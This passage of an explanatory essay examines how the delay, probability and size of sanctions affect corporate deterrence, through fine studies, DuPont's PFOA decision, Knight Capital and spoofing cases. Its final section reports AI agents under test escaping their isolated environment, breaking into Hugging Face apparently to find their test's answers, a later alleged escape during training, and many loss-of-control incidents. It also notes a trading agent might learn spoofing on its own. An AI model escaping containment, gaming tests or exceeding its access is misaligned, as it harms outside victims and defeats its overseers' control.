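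Some of these studies may also understate the deterrent effect. A researcher who compares fined companies with unfined ones in the same state assumes that the fine did not affect the unfined ones, but Shimshack and Ward found that it affected both groups almost equally. If violations fall by 67% at the fined mill and 64% at its neighbours, the researcher finds a difference of only three points and concludes that fines barely work. It is unclear how many of the reviewed studies have this flaw, but it would push their results towards zero.

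Simpson and colleagues suggest another reason why companies might respond less than individuals. They cite the economist Kenneth Boulding, who in 1953 compared the corporation to an elephant that plods along without noticing its riders. A manager may know the inspector personally and can lose her job over a violation. The company as a whole may take years to change course, which would add to the delay caused by the courts.

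A later meta-analysis by much the same team, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), combined 80 results from 58 studies and found no stronger evidence of deterrence. Among measures used on their own, only regulatory policy deterred companies significantly, and its effect was inconsistent across types of study. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) sets out a plan for an updated review, which an online map of research on the rule of law lists as ongoing.

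### Separating delay from probability and size

Firms seem to respond to expected liability, at least when it changes by a large and easily noticed amount. But the argument about the speed gap depends on how much a firm's response shrinks when the sanction comes later. Measuring that would require changing T in the formula while p and F stay the same, which none of these studies did.

| Study | What changed for firms | Part of the expected sanction that moved | Time until payment |
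|---|---|---|---|
| Shimshack and Ward | A regulator fined a mill in the same state | Belief about probability, and perhaps size | Over five months on average |
| Zabinski and Black | States capped damages for pain and suffering | Size, and probably the chance of a lawsuit | Often years |
| Boomhower | Texas required insurance | The amount a firm could not escape, and the date of payment | Premiums due while the firm operates |
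| Akey and Appel | Parents became harder to sue | Probability that anyone with money pays | Possibly decades |

The mills come closest to isolating the effect of a fine's probability. Detection was nearly immediate, and the fine arrived after about the same delay whether managers thought it likely or unlikely. The 24 fines averaged about $2,700 per violation across all 423 violations. At a discount rate of 10%, a five-month wait reduces that by only about $100, so the delay could hardly have mattered to managers who did the calculation.

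Even here, the effect of a fine's size is hard to separate from the effect of its probability. Shimshack and Ward estimated that a 1% larger fine reduces violations by about 0.11%, so doubling a fine would prevent roughly 7% of them. This is much smaller than the 64% reduction from having any fine at all, which suggests that the mills cared more about whether the regulator would act than about the amount. But the estimate for size combines both effects, because the largest differences in the data are between states with some fines and states with none.

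Caps on damages pose a similar problem. American malpractice lawyers usually work for a share of the award, so a lawyer may turn down a patient if a cap cuts the value of the case from $1.4 million to $650,000. The cap then makes a lawsuit less likely as well as less costly. Where hospitals became less safe, either change could have been the cause.

The drillers in Boomhower's study had to pay sooner, because a premium replaced a judgment that might have come years later. On the same day, they also lost the ability to escape liability through bankruptcy. This second change could explain all of the improvement in their record, and the theory of judgment-proof firms would lead us to expect it to explain a large part.

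Akey and Appel's result is the most relevant evidence on long delays, although it is indirect. A payment 17 years away, the gap between the sale of the Muskegon business and the government's lawsuit, is worth about 20 cents on the dollar at a 10% discount rate. If firms ignored liabilities that remote, a ruling about who would pay them should not have affected emissions. Emissions rose, so at least some firms had been taking distant cleanup bills into account. Some of the pressure may have come sooner, for example from banks that asked about contamination before lending to a subsidiary or its parent. That would still be deterrence through expected liability, but it would depend on lenders knowing about the waste.

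The finding cannot show how much cleaner the same plants would have been if courts had acted within two years. The 5% to 9% increase measures the effect of removing part of a slow and uncertain threat. A quick threat might have had an effect several times as large, or only slightly larger.

A cleaner test would, in principle, use states that raise the interest defendants owe on late judgments or switch from simple to compound interest. These changes make delay more expensive for defendants but barely change the probability of losing or the original award. Comparing accident rates in such a state with those in its neighbours, among firms that could afford to pay, would come close to measuring the effect of T alone.

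## DuPont and PFOA: a firm that expected to be sued

No study of firms isolates the effect of delay, but one company's internal documents make it possible to estimate what delay was worth in a single decision. From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon, the non-stick coating, at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. The plant released PFOA into the Ohio River, the air and unmarked landfills. Lawsuits forced DuPont to hand over its memos and emails, which Shapira and Zingales used to reconstruct what its managers knew and when.

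### What managers knew in 1984

By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that the chemical does not break down and builds up in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored seven pregnant workers, and two of their babies had eye and nostril defects. It moved women out of the unit but told neither the authorities nor nearby residents.

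In 1984 DuPont sent employees to quietly collect tap water around the plant, and the samples contained PFOA. That May, the heads of its business units met at headquarters to consider whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but install equipment to cut emissions, or carry on as before. They understood that the legal and medical departments favoured stopping. DuPont carried on as before and more than doubled production.

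According to extracts from a memo about the meeting, published by the environmental campaign group EWG, the managers agreed that corporate image and liability would decide the matter. They defined liability as the "incremental liability from this point on if we do nothing", since they believed DuPont was already liable for the previous 32 years. In economic theory, this is the liability a firm should weigh, because only future liability depends on what it does next. Shapira and Zingales quote insiders who called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", but date the phrase to the 1980s in one place and to the early 1990s in another.

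### Rebuilding the calculation

DuPont estimated that an incinerator for the emissions would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales put the 1984 present value of that cost at $18.8 million. Giving up PFOA would have endangered profits of $100 million to $200 million a year, which they value at about $1.1 billion in 1984.

They then added up the sanctions DuPont paid up to 2017, excluding a 2001 settlement of undisclosed size, and discounted them at 9.8%, the rate on short-term US Treasury bills in 1984.

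| Year | What DuPont paid for | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | A state fine | $0.2 million | under $0.1 million |
| 2005 | A class action over drinking water, a health study and medical monitoring, and a federal case | $473.5 million | $66 million |
| 2017 | About 3,500 personal injury suits | $670 million | $31 million |
| Total | | $1.14 billion | $97 million |

Shapira and Zingales round the $97 million total to $100 million. The incinerator, which cost $18.8 million, was worth buying only if the chance of these sanctions exceeded 18.8 divided by 97, or about 19%. Below that, a manager who cared only about shareholders' money would have continued to pollute, even if she had foreseen the size of every payment. Even certain sanctions would not have justified giving up PFOA altogether, because $97 million is less than a tenth of the profits at stake.

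They write that a $1 billion sanction in 2017 is equivalent to $100 million in 1984, but discounted at 9.8% it is worth only about $46 million. The $100 million figure depends on the 2005 payments, which are about two fifths of the total but two thirds of its 1984 value.

Shapira and Zingales estimated the harm at $369 million in 1984 dollars, nearly 20 times the cost of the incinerator that would have prevented it. They counted only the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts and six diseases that an independent science panel had linked to PFOA. They used the low end of the panel's estimates, which still implied 21 extra cases of kidney cancer and 140 of thyroid disease a year. They valued a lost life at $3.6 million and left out environmental damage and the reduced quality of life of people who fell ill. If DuPont had expected any liability to equal that full amount, a 5% chance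 of paying it would have justified the incinerator.

### How firm the 19% is

The threshold depends on the assumptions. About $350 million of the 2005 total is the estimated value of the health study and monitoring that DuPont agreed to fund. Without it, the sanctions are worth $48 million in 1984 and the threshold rises to 39%. The threshold also rises to 39% if the incinerator would have prevented only half of the sanctions. That is plausible, because some of the claims must have concerned pollution from before 1984, which the managers had treated as already lost.

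Other changes lower the threshold. The $18.8 million figure appears to be based on the incinerator running forever. If it had run only until 2013, when DuPont stopped using PFOA, it would have cost about $15 million and the threshold would be about 16%.

DuPont and its successor companies have also continued to pay. MarketBeat (2021) reported an $83 million settlement of about 95 more cases. CBS News' *Chemours to pay $450 million in first federal settlement over PFAS* describes that agreement and an earlier one to pay New Jersey up to $2 billion. PFAS is the chemical family that includes PFOA, and DuPont created Chemours in 2015 to take over the business. Claims Journal's *Chemours, DuPont, Corteva Settle North Carolina 'Forever Chemicals' Claims for $455M* (2026) covers the latest settlement. Much of this money concerns other plants and other chemicals. Even if all of it, nearly $3 billion,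 were a sanction for the 1984 decision, it would add only about $64 million to the value in 1984, and the threshold would fall to about 12%.

No document records what probability the managers had in mind. Shapira and Zingales argue that it must have been below 19%, and their best evidence is an amnesty in 1991. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered reduced penalties to chemical companies that reported risks they had withheld. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. A manager in 1984 could reasonably have thought that companies usually went unpunished for not reporting risks.

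They also point to four lucky events behind the sanctions. The Tennants, the farming family who sued first, found a lawyer, Robert Bilott, who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to read their files. DuPont's staff wrote candid emails before they understood that a court could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a dangerous substance to claim the cost of health checks before they fell ill. Bilott's team then used money from the class action to test the blood of about 65,000 people, which gave the science panel its data. If each event had an even chance, all four would occur about 6% of the time.

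This part of the argument is weaker. Any detailed history looks improbable in advance, and PFOA could have come to light in other ways. Bilott learned of PFOA because 3M announced that it would stop making the chemical, after one of its employees had reported concerns to a regulator. The 6% is the chance of only one route to a large sanction, so the chance of any large sanction must have been higher.

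DuPont's executives may even have expected a lawsuit. When the company's scientists asked in 1991 for money to study PFOA further, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued." But a lawsuit does not have to lead to a billion dollars in sanctions. Around the same time, DuPont paid $120 million to settle a class action over faulty plumbing parts. A sanction of that size in 2005 would have been worth $17 million in 1984, less than the cost of the incinerator, so preventing the pollution would have lost money even if managers had been certain of the sanction.

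The assumption of perfect foresight therefore probably understates how attractive pollution looked, but it also leaves out a simpler explanation, that managers did not think the pollution was dangerous. Schmid's *C-8 Meeting Summary*, the memo that EWG quoted, recorded a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of PFOA (which the company called C-8) was not a health hazard. Managers who believed this had no reason to weigh a late sanction against an early profit. Shapira and Zingales reply that the memo left out key facts about the chemical and that damaging knowledge stayed in separate parts of the company. That suggests the business managers were badly informed, which is a different failure from discounting a distant sanction.

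### Late discovery and slow procedure

Changing the payment dates while keeping the sum the same shows how much the delay could have mattered.

| When DuPont pays the $1.14 billion | Value in 1984 | Chance of paying that would justify the incinerator |
|---|---|---|
| All in 1984 | $1,144 million | 1.6% |
| After the same procedure, but with discovery in 1984 | $476 million | 4% |
| All in 2001, when the first suit settled | $233 million | 8% |
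| On the actual dates | $97 million | 19% |
| All in 2017 | $52 million | 36% |

If the managers thought the chance was between 1.6% and 19%, the delay made an otherwise unprofitable decision profitable. If they thought it was below 1.6%, even a court that ruled immediately would not have deterred them.

Discounted to 1984, DuPont's payments were worth the same as a single payment of the whole sum about 26 years later. About 17 of those years were detection lag, counting to 2001, and the other nine were procedure lag. The two counterfactuals in the table suggest that detection lag mattered more. Faster courts alone would have cut the threshold from 19% to 8%, while discovery in 1984 with the same slow courts would have cut it to 4%. Earlier discovery would also have stopped the harm sooner, which would have reduced the sanctions but spared most of the victims.

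The date of discovery is a matter of judgement. The Tennants suspected the plant in the mid-1990s, when their cattle died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill, but they had never heard of PFOA. The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Public Meeting Regarding C8* (2002) lists a March 2001 legal letter among the reasons the state began to investigate.

Part of the procedure lag came from the time the research took. DuPont agreed in 2004 to let the independent panel examine PFOA's effects on health, and the injury suits depended on the panel's findings, which it finished in 2012. After test trials in 2015 and 2016 produced awards of $1.6 million to $12.5 million, DuPont (2017) announced the settlement, half of which Chemours would pay. Both companies denied wrongdoing. More judges could not have shortened the eight years of research, but some of it could have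 started earlier if DuPont had paid for the study its scientists requested in 1991.

### How secrecy kept the harm hidden

Shapira and Zingales argue that companies like DuPont create part of the delay themselves. One of DuPont's own lawyers held workshops for employees on how to avoid leaving a paper trail about PFOA. In 1994 the company sent executives numbered copies of a memo on the chemical's effects and required them to return the copies for shredding. DuPont also used several names for PFOA in its reports to regulators, which made it harder for them to connect the reports.

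The law did little to overcome this secrecy. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 treated chemicals already on the market as safe until someone showed otherwise, and the EPA could not require tests without evidence of a substantial risk. The agency depended on companies for that evidence, and DuPont eventually settled claims that it had failed to provide it. According to the EPA's statement, as reposted by Nexreg, DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty, then the largest of its kind that the agency had obtained under any environmental law, and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. Discounted at 9.8% a year, the $16.5 million total was worth $2.3 million in 1984, about an eighth of the cost of the incinerator.

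DuPont did not warn its shareholders either. *The Shareholder's Right To Know More* (Lewis, 2005), a report for a group of DuPont shareholders, concluded that the company had been collecting data and worrying about liability long before it told them.

Secrecy continued after the Tennants sued. DuPont and the state regulator jointly appointed a team to assess PFOA's toxicity, and the team raised the acceptable level in drinking water from 1 part per billion, which DuPont had set for itself, to 150. The team's head had destroyed her notes, but the judge ordered a search of her computer, which showed that she had originally favoured 1 part per billion. DuPont's leading expert on the chemical had also destroyed documents, and the judge decided to instruct the jury to assume that they would have hurt the company's case.

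DuPont took more care with its workers. It set strict exposure limits for them, and managers at the 1984 meeting were assured that exposure was below those limits. The memo contains no similar assurance about the people who drank the water. One possible reason is that a sick worker is easier to connect to a factory than a sick neighbour who has never heard of the chemical, so the company could expect workers' claims sooner. The documents do not show whether this was the reason, and DuPont may simply have felt more responsible for its own staff.

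### Why reputation did not fill the gap

Concern for their reputations could have restrained the managers while the courts were slow, but the bad press came too late to affect most of them. Shapira and Zingales searched news archives for the executives named in the key documents and found that the press had connected only the chief medical officer with the scandal, although business managers had made the decision. Of the 29 people who sat on DuPont's board in 1984, 19 had died or retired by 2003, when the press first took a serious interest in PFOA.

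DuPont's later chief executives fared well. Chad Holliday, who led the company for most of the 2000s, wrote a well-received book on sustainable business and went on to chair Bank of America and Shell, both of which cited his commitment to sustainability.

The company itself could not retire, so delay alone should not have protected its reputation. But customers and investors can act on bad news only after it comes out, spreads and seems credible. The local press depended on DuPont's advertising, and the Tennants found that people left restaurants when the family came in. National reporters took up the story only after lawsuits had produced documents they could safely quote. Even then, customers had little reason to stop buying from DuPont. Research on corporate scandals finds that companies lose much less business when they harm outsiders than when they cheat the people they trade with.

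Creating Chemours gave DuPont another way to distance itself, and DuPont referred press questions about the trials to the new company. Shapira and Zingales do not claim that PFOA was the main reason for the split, but the split left a company with limited means responsible for the plant. When the EPA settled with Chemours in June 2026, it reviewed the company's finances and based the $22.5 million civil penalty on what Chemours could pay, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Announces $450 Million Settlement with PFAS Manufacturer* (2026). DuPont still kept some of the cost. DuPont (2021) announced that it would share the cost of older claims with Chemours and Corteva, its former agriculture business.

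### Why larger fines could increase secrecy

A larger sanction can make hiding evidence more worthwhile, as Shapira and Zingales fear. Suppose a company faces a sanction worth $100 million today and has a 30% chance of paying it. Workshops, shredding and silence would cost $3 million and cut the chance to 5%.

| | Sanction worth $100 million | Sanction worth $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the pollution | $18.8 million | $18.8 million |
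| Pollute without hiding it | $30 million | $60 million |
| Pollute and hide it | $8 million | $13 million |

If the sanction doubles, the company gains $47 million by hiding the pollution rather than polluting openly, up from $22 million, and it still does not prevent the pollution. A sanction of about $63 million would be enough to deter the company if it could not hide anything. Because it can, the sanction has to exceed $316 million, about five times as much. Larger fines can still work in this example, but below that level they only make hiding more attractive.

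### Remedies aimed at information and time

Shapira and Zingales therefore put more weight on exposing harm. They propose rewarding employees who report pollution. At the 15% share that informers receive under American fraud law, the reward would have been about $100 million on the 2017 settlement alone. One DuPont insider later said he had kept silent because he would not go against the paycheck that supported his family. An informer in 1984 could not have proved illnesses that took years to appear, but he could have shown that the company was withholding test results. Informers would not have to wait for regulators, who in this case were slow to act even after victims and their lawyers had alerted them.

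Other remedies would make companies produce knowledge. A court could order a polluter to fund independent research or, as in West Virginia, pay for health checks before anyone falls ill. Allowing claims for health checks also brings the sanction forward, because people can sue over exposure without waiting for a disease. DuPont's promise in the class action settlement to fund monitoring and research accounts for about half of the total 1984 value of its sanctions.

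Secret settlements pose a harder problem. A company may pay one victim extra for silence, leaving the next victim to build a case from nothing. Shapira and Zingales would tax secret settlements, with exceptions for genuine privacy concerns. Other scholars argue that secrecy can help deterrence, because a shrewd victim can demand the full value of the claims the company hopes to avoid. But the victim would need to know roughly how many other people the company has harmed, and the Tennants could not have known that.

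To address the delay between discovery and payment, Shapira and Zingales recommend more generous prejudgment interest and penalties for stalling. They calculate that paying ten years sooner would have raised the 1984 value of DuPont's sanctions to $255 million and lowered the threshold to 7.4%. For payment twenty years sooner, they report a value of $746 million, but using their discount rate, the value is about $650 million and the threshold is 2.9%.

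Payment can also take years after the parties agree on a sum. According to ChemXplore's *DuPont, Chemours and Corteva settle PFAS claims tied to Fayetteville Works*, the companies will pay North Carolina $455 million over 15 years, which they estimate has a present value of about $355 million.

Shapira and Zingales would also reverse the burden of proof for chemicals that never break down, requiring companies to show they are safe before selling them. They concede that this would be difficult. Even European regulators, who are generally more cautious than American ones, need substantial evidence to classify a chemical as persistent, and industry lobbying has held back their proposals to restrict the whole PFAS family.

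## Harm done in minutes or days: automated trading and the AI agent incidents of 2026

DuPont's managers had decades to change their minds, while staff at Knight Capital had 45 minutes. On the morning of 1 August 2012, a software fault at Knight, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The resulting trades cost the firm more than $460 million. More than fourteen months later, the SEC fined it $12 million.

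### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight installed new code on its order-routing servers over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When customers' orders reached it, the old code split each one into smaller orders and kept sending them, because Knight had moved the counter that was meant to stop it and had never retested the code. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which spread the fault to them. The fault turned 212 customer orders into four million trades.

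The penalty was 2.6% of what Knight had already lost, or about 70 seconds of losses at the average rate. Imposing it sooner would hardly have changed that proportion, since the delay reduced the fine's present value by only about $1.3 million at a 10% discount rate.

Knight's managers did not know about the danger, and people give no weight to a sanction, whatever its size or date, for an event they have not imagined. If they had vaguely suspected it and put the chance at one in 10,000 a year, their expected loss before any fine would have been $46,000 a year, and the fine would have added $1,200.

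A defender of deterrence can reply that the sanction only has to influence policies, such as whether a second technician checks new code. The SEC found that a written rule requiring this check could have averted the event. But Knight already faced the threat of sanctions under the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, which was meant to produce such policies. The rule required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and their chief executives to certify those controls every year.

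Knight responded to the rule before it took effect in July 2011. Its compliance department reviewed the firm's controls and judged them adequate, but the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, Knight mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, and it fixed only the system that had failed. Under the threat of a sanction, Knight did put in effort, but on risks its staff already knew about. Its lawyers also had no earlier decisions to show them what the rule required, because the case against Knight was the first the agency brought under it, as the SEC (2013) said when it announced the fine.

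An automatic stop would have done far more. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Knight mistakenly bought or sold short about $6.65 billion of shares, an average of $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit could have halted the trading within a second or so. Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen that did not display the limits.

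Knight's case is unusual because most of the loss fell on the firm that made the mistake. Other traders got better or worse prices than they should have, and the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10%, but nobody had a stronger reason than Knight to prevent a repeat. A firm whose software harms only other people lacks that reason, so deterring it depends much more on the law.

### Michael Coscia's decoy orders

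Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, so that other traders see supply or demand that does not exist. Because spoofing is planned, the person who devises it can take the penalty into account. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned it in American futures markets, where people trade contracts to buy or sell goods at a later date. The maximum penalty is $1 million and ten years in prison for each count, according to *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020).

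Michael Coscia, who owned a high-frequency trading firm, began spoofing in August 2011. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), the appeal court's opinion, describes one round of trading in copper futures. Coscia offered five contracts for sale slightly above the market price, then placed large buy orders at rising prices. The apparent demand pushed the price up, and his five contracts sold. He then did the reverse, offering 184 contracts at falling prices to buy five back more cheaply. He cancelled the large orders as soon as they had moved the price. A full round took about two-thirds of a second, and his programs repeated it tens of thousands of times. He made $1.4 million in ten weeks.

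| Date | Event | Time since Coscia began |
|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | The ten weeks of spoofing end | 10 weeks |
| October 2014 | A grand jury indicts him | 3 years 2 months |
| November 2015 | A jury convicts him | 4 years 3 months |
| July 2016 | A judge sentences him to three years in prison | 4 years 11 months |
| August 2017 | The appeal court upholds the conviction | 6 years |

The jury reached its verdict in an hour, according to Jim Hamilton Blog (2016). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, had already ordered Coscia to pay $2.8 million, twice his gain. Even with no delay, that penalty would have deterred a risk-neutral trader only if he had expected at least a 50% chance of having to pay it.

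Prison makes the sanction much larger. Suppose Coscia would have paid $10 million to avoid three years in prison. Discounted at 10% a year from his sentencing back to the day he began spoofing, that is about $6.3 million, so a 22% chance of prison would have outweighed his $1.4 million profit. If he had been sentenced immediately, a 14% chance would have been enough.

The delay therefore weakened the threat, but the real chance of prison was probably well below both figures. Mondaq's *Spoofing Under US and UK Law* reports that the Justice Department charged only four people with futures spoofing between 2011 and 2017. Coscia was the first, and his indictment "came as a shock to the futures industry", according to Mondaq's *High Frequency Trader Sentenced in First Criminal Spoofing Case*. His conviction was the first under the ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Spoofing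 Conviction Gives Teeth to Dodd-Frank in Prosecuting Commodities Violations* (2015), so in 2011 a trader's lawyer had no conviction to point to.

Private lawsuits could not have made up for the shortage of prosecutions. One trading firm testified that it lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, and another that it lost $10,000 in an hour. A third thought it had probably lost a few hundred thousand dollars, which might be worth suing over, but futures traders do not know who is on the other side of a trade. Judge Ripple accepted that nobody could reasonably calculate all the losses across thousands of anonymous trades, and let the sentencing judge use Coscia's profit instead.

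Speed also affects the chance of a conviction. *How to Tackle Spoofing Through Market Design* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) argues that fast trading makes spoofers hard to catch, because regulators have to process millions of records a day, many of them for orders that traders cancelled legitimately. Spoofers also often trade in amounts too small to move prices noticeably.

But automation left prosecutors with unusually good evidence of Coscia's intent. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy". The software cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or once any part of them had filled. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders led to trades, compared with only 0.08% of his large ones. A trader who cancels an order by hand can claim to have changed his mind, but that is much harder to believe when the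 cancellation was programmed in advance.

### Whether spoofers respond to legal risk

It is unclear whether Coscia's conviction reduced spoofing. The most relevant evidence on how spoofers respond to the law ends in July 2011, a few weeks before he began spoofing.

Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023), in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, studied 127 Canadian stocks using records that identified each trader by a code. Because they could not observe intent, they looked for cases where a trader placed an order, added a larger one on the opposite side within a second, and cancelled the larger one within a second of the smaller one being filled or cancelled. They found an average of 128 of these apparent manipulation attempts per stock per day, about five of which succeeded.

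Just under half of the companies also listed their shares in the United States, which exposed anyone who manipulated those shares to American law. Brogaard and colleagues identified twelve occasions when the SEC announced a serious step in a manipulation case, such as charges or a final judgment. In the five days after an announcement, spoofing in the US-listed shares fell by 0.19 standard deviations relative to spoofing in shares listed only in Canada.

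The fall around the Dodd-Frank Act was much larger, at 1.26 standard deviations. It began after the Senate passed the bill in May 2010, and the president's signature in July made no noticeable difference. If the law caused the fall, expected liability deterred traders even from tricks that take a second, and did so before the law was in force, let alone applied by a court.

There are, however, good reasons for caution. The study measured the effect of SEC announcements over only five days, and the effect of a fine on paper mills faded after about a year. Dodd-Frank banned spoofing in futures, not shares, so the explanation relies partly on traders expecting more scrutiny generally. The period before the Senate vote was less than three weeks long and included the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices. Spoofing in US-listed shares may have been unusually high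 in those weeks and fallen for other reasons.

Spoofing cases continued. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) reports that the CFTC filed and resolved 16 of them in 2020 alone, including one with a record $920 million settlement. Williams and Skrzypacz report that this settlement was with JPMorgan Chase, for eight years of spoofing. More cases could mean that more traders were spoofing or that regulators were looking harder, so the count doesn't show whether the threat deterred traders.

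*Learning Not to Spoof* also identifies a gap in the law that affects AI agents. Under CFTC guidance, reckless trading is not spoofing, so a trading agent that learns the tactic on its own may not break the law. Coscia's instructions to his programmer were evidence of his intent, but a program that learns by trial and error receives no such instructions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could find weaknesses in software. It had not told them to break into Hugging Face, and they were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment.

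About 700 agents took part in the hack of Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and believe the agents were looking for the answers to their test. That averages two to five actions a minute, which a small team of people could match. The harm grew more because nobody stopped the agents for days than because they were fast.

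The detection lag was short, compared with about 17 years in DuPont's case. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, and it made this public the next day.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the attack | What the companies did | What courts and officials faced or did |
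|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | 3 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | |
| 21 July | 8 | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible | |
| 18 August | 36 | OpenAI announces a pause in some of its training | |
| 26 August | 44 | OpenAI publishes its full account | |
| 20 September | 69 | Another OpenAI agent allegedly escapes during training | |
| 29 September | 78 | OpenAI is holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra | A non-profit group sues OpenAI |
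| 30 September | 79 | | An official confirms a federal investigation of AI developers |
| October | | | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
| 16 November | 126 | | California sues OpenAI |

The legal response to the AI agent incidents was quicker than in the trading cases. Coscia was indicted three years after his last spoofed order, while OpenAI faced a lawsuit within eleven weeks. But these were only first steps, and no court had ruled on either lawsuit by mid-November. If the California case took 33.7 months to reach trial, the median for federal civil cases, the trial would begin around September 2029.

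The July attack may not have been an isolated failure. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint also says OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. Not all of the 80 were cyberattacks, and California has yet to prove its allegations.

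The incident on 20 September resembles Knight's 45-minute trading failure. According to the complaint, OpenAI had by then strengthened its security and detected the agent's behaviour within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. A judgment in 2029 could not shorten that run, but it could give a company a reason to install an automatic stop.

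### Who sued, and for how much

Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, did not sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, a Romanian report that draws partly on Politico. If a company with a documented break-in and a known culprit prefers to negotiate, smaller victims of AI agents are even less likely to go to court. A private deal can still be costly for the culprit, though, and the possibility of a lawsuit strengthens the victim's bargaining position.

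The group that did sue, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), was not a victim of the attack. It argues that it was harmed because it had to divert resources to explaining the incident to regulators and the public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. It wants the court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", and LASST may struggle to show that its own spending gives it the right to sue. LASST's complaint accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. OpenAI gained from the testing while Hugging Face bore much of the damage, whereas Knight bore the losses from its own error.

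California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has a stronger legal position because he can sue without having been harmed. His 31-page complaint accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, including misleading the public about safety. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them.

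He is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. With the two OpenAI entities named so far, 80 incidents would cost $400,000 if a court treated each as one violation, or $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 recovered actions. OpenAI's liability would therefore grow with every act only if the court counted acts separately. The counting method matters far more than a 33.7-month wait for trial, which would reduce the value of either sum by about a quarter.

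The surrendered profits could be worth far more, but they would be hard to calculate. Someone would have to estimate what OpenAI earned by testing its models with weaker safeguards, much as Shapira and Zingales estimated what DuPont gained by not installing an incinerator.

### What OpenAI could have expected

OpenAI cannot easily claim to have been ignorant in the way Knight was. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack on Hugging Face, and notes that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that LASST also claims OpenAI knew agents were out of control. If these claims are true, managers could have weighed the risk before July even if they did not foresee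 this particular attack.

In that case, either the expected sanction was too small or managers misjudged it, and both explanations are plausible. No court had ruled on an AI developer's liability for a break-in by its own agents during a test, so lawyers could offer only a rough forecast. The company also had to weigh any liability against the value of moving quickly, and Bonta says it put speed ahead of safety.

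### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI's first pause came six weeks before anyone sued it over the attack. The company stopped some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). No lawsuit or judgment over the attack can have caused the pause, but OpenAI may have paused because it expected one.

The company had reasons to expect legal trouble. By November at least eight states were suing it over harm that they attribute to ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press. British Columbia was suing over a mass school shooting, as AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was also investigating AI developers. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported on 30 September that an official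 had confirmed the investigation. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it had started before OpenAI disclosed the July attack, so the attack cannot explain why the FTC began to investigate. If OpenAI knew about the investigation in August, the pause may partly have been a response to it.

Reputation is an equally good explanation. Unlike DuPont's pollution, the attack on Hugging Face had one named victim and an admitted culprit within days. Hugging Face was an outsider, but OpenAI sells agents that work inside its customers' systems, so those customers could easily imagine the same thing happening to them.

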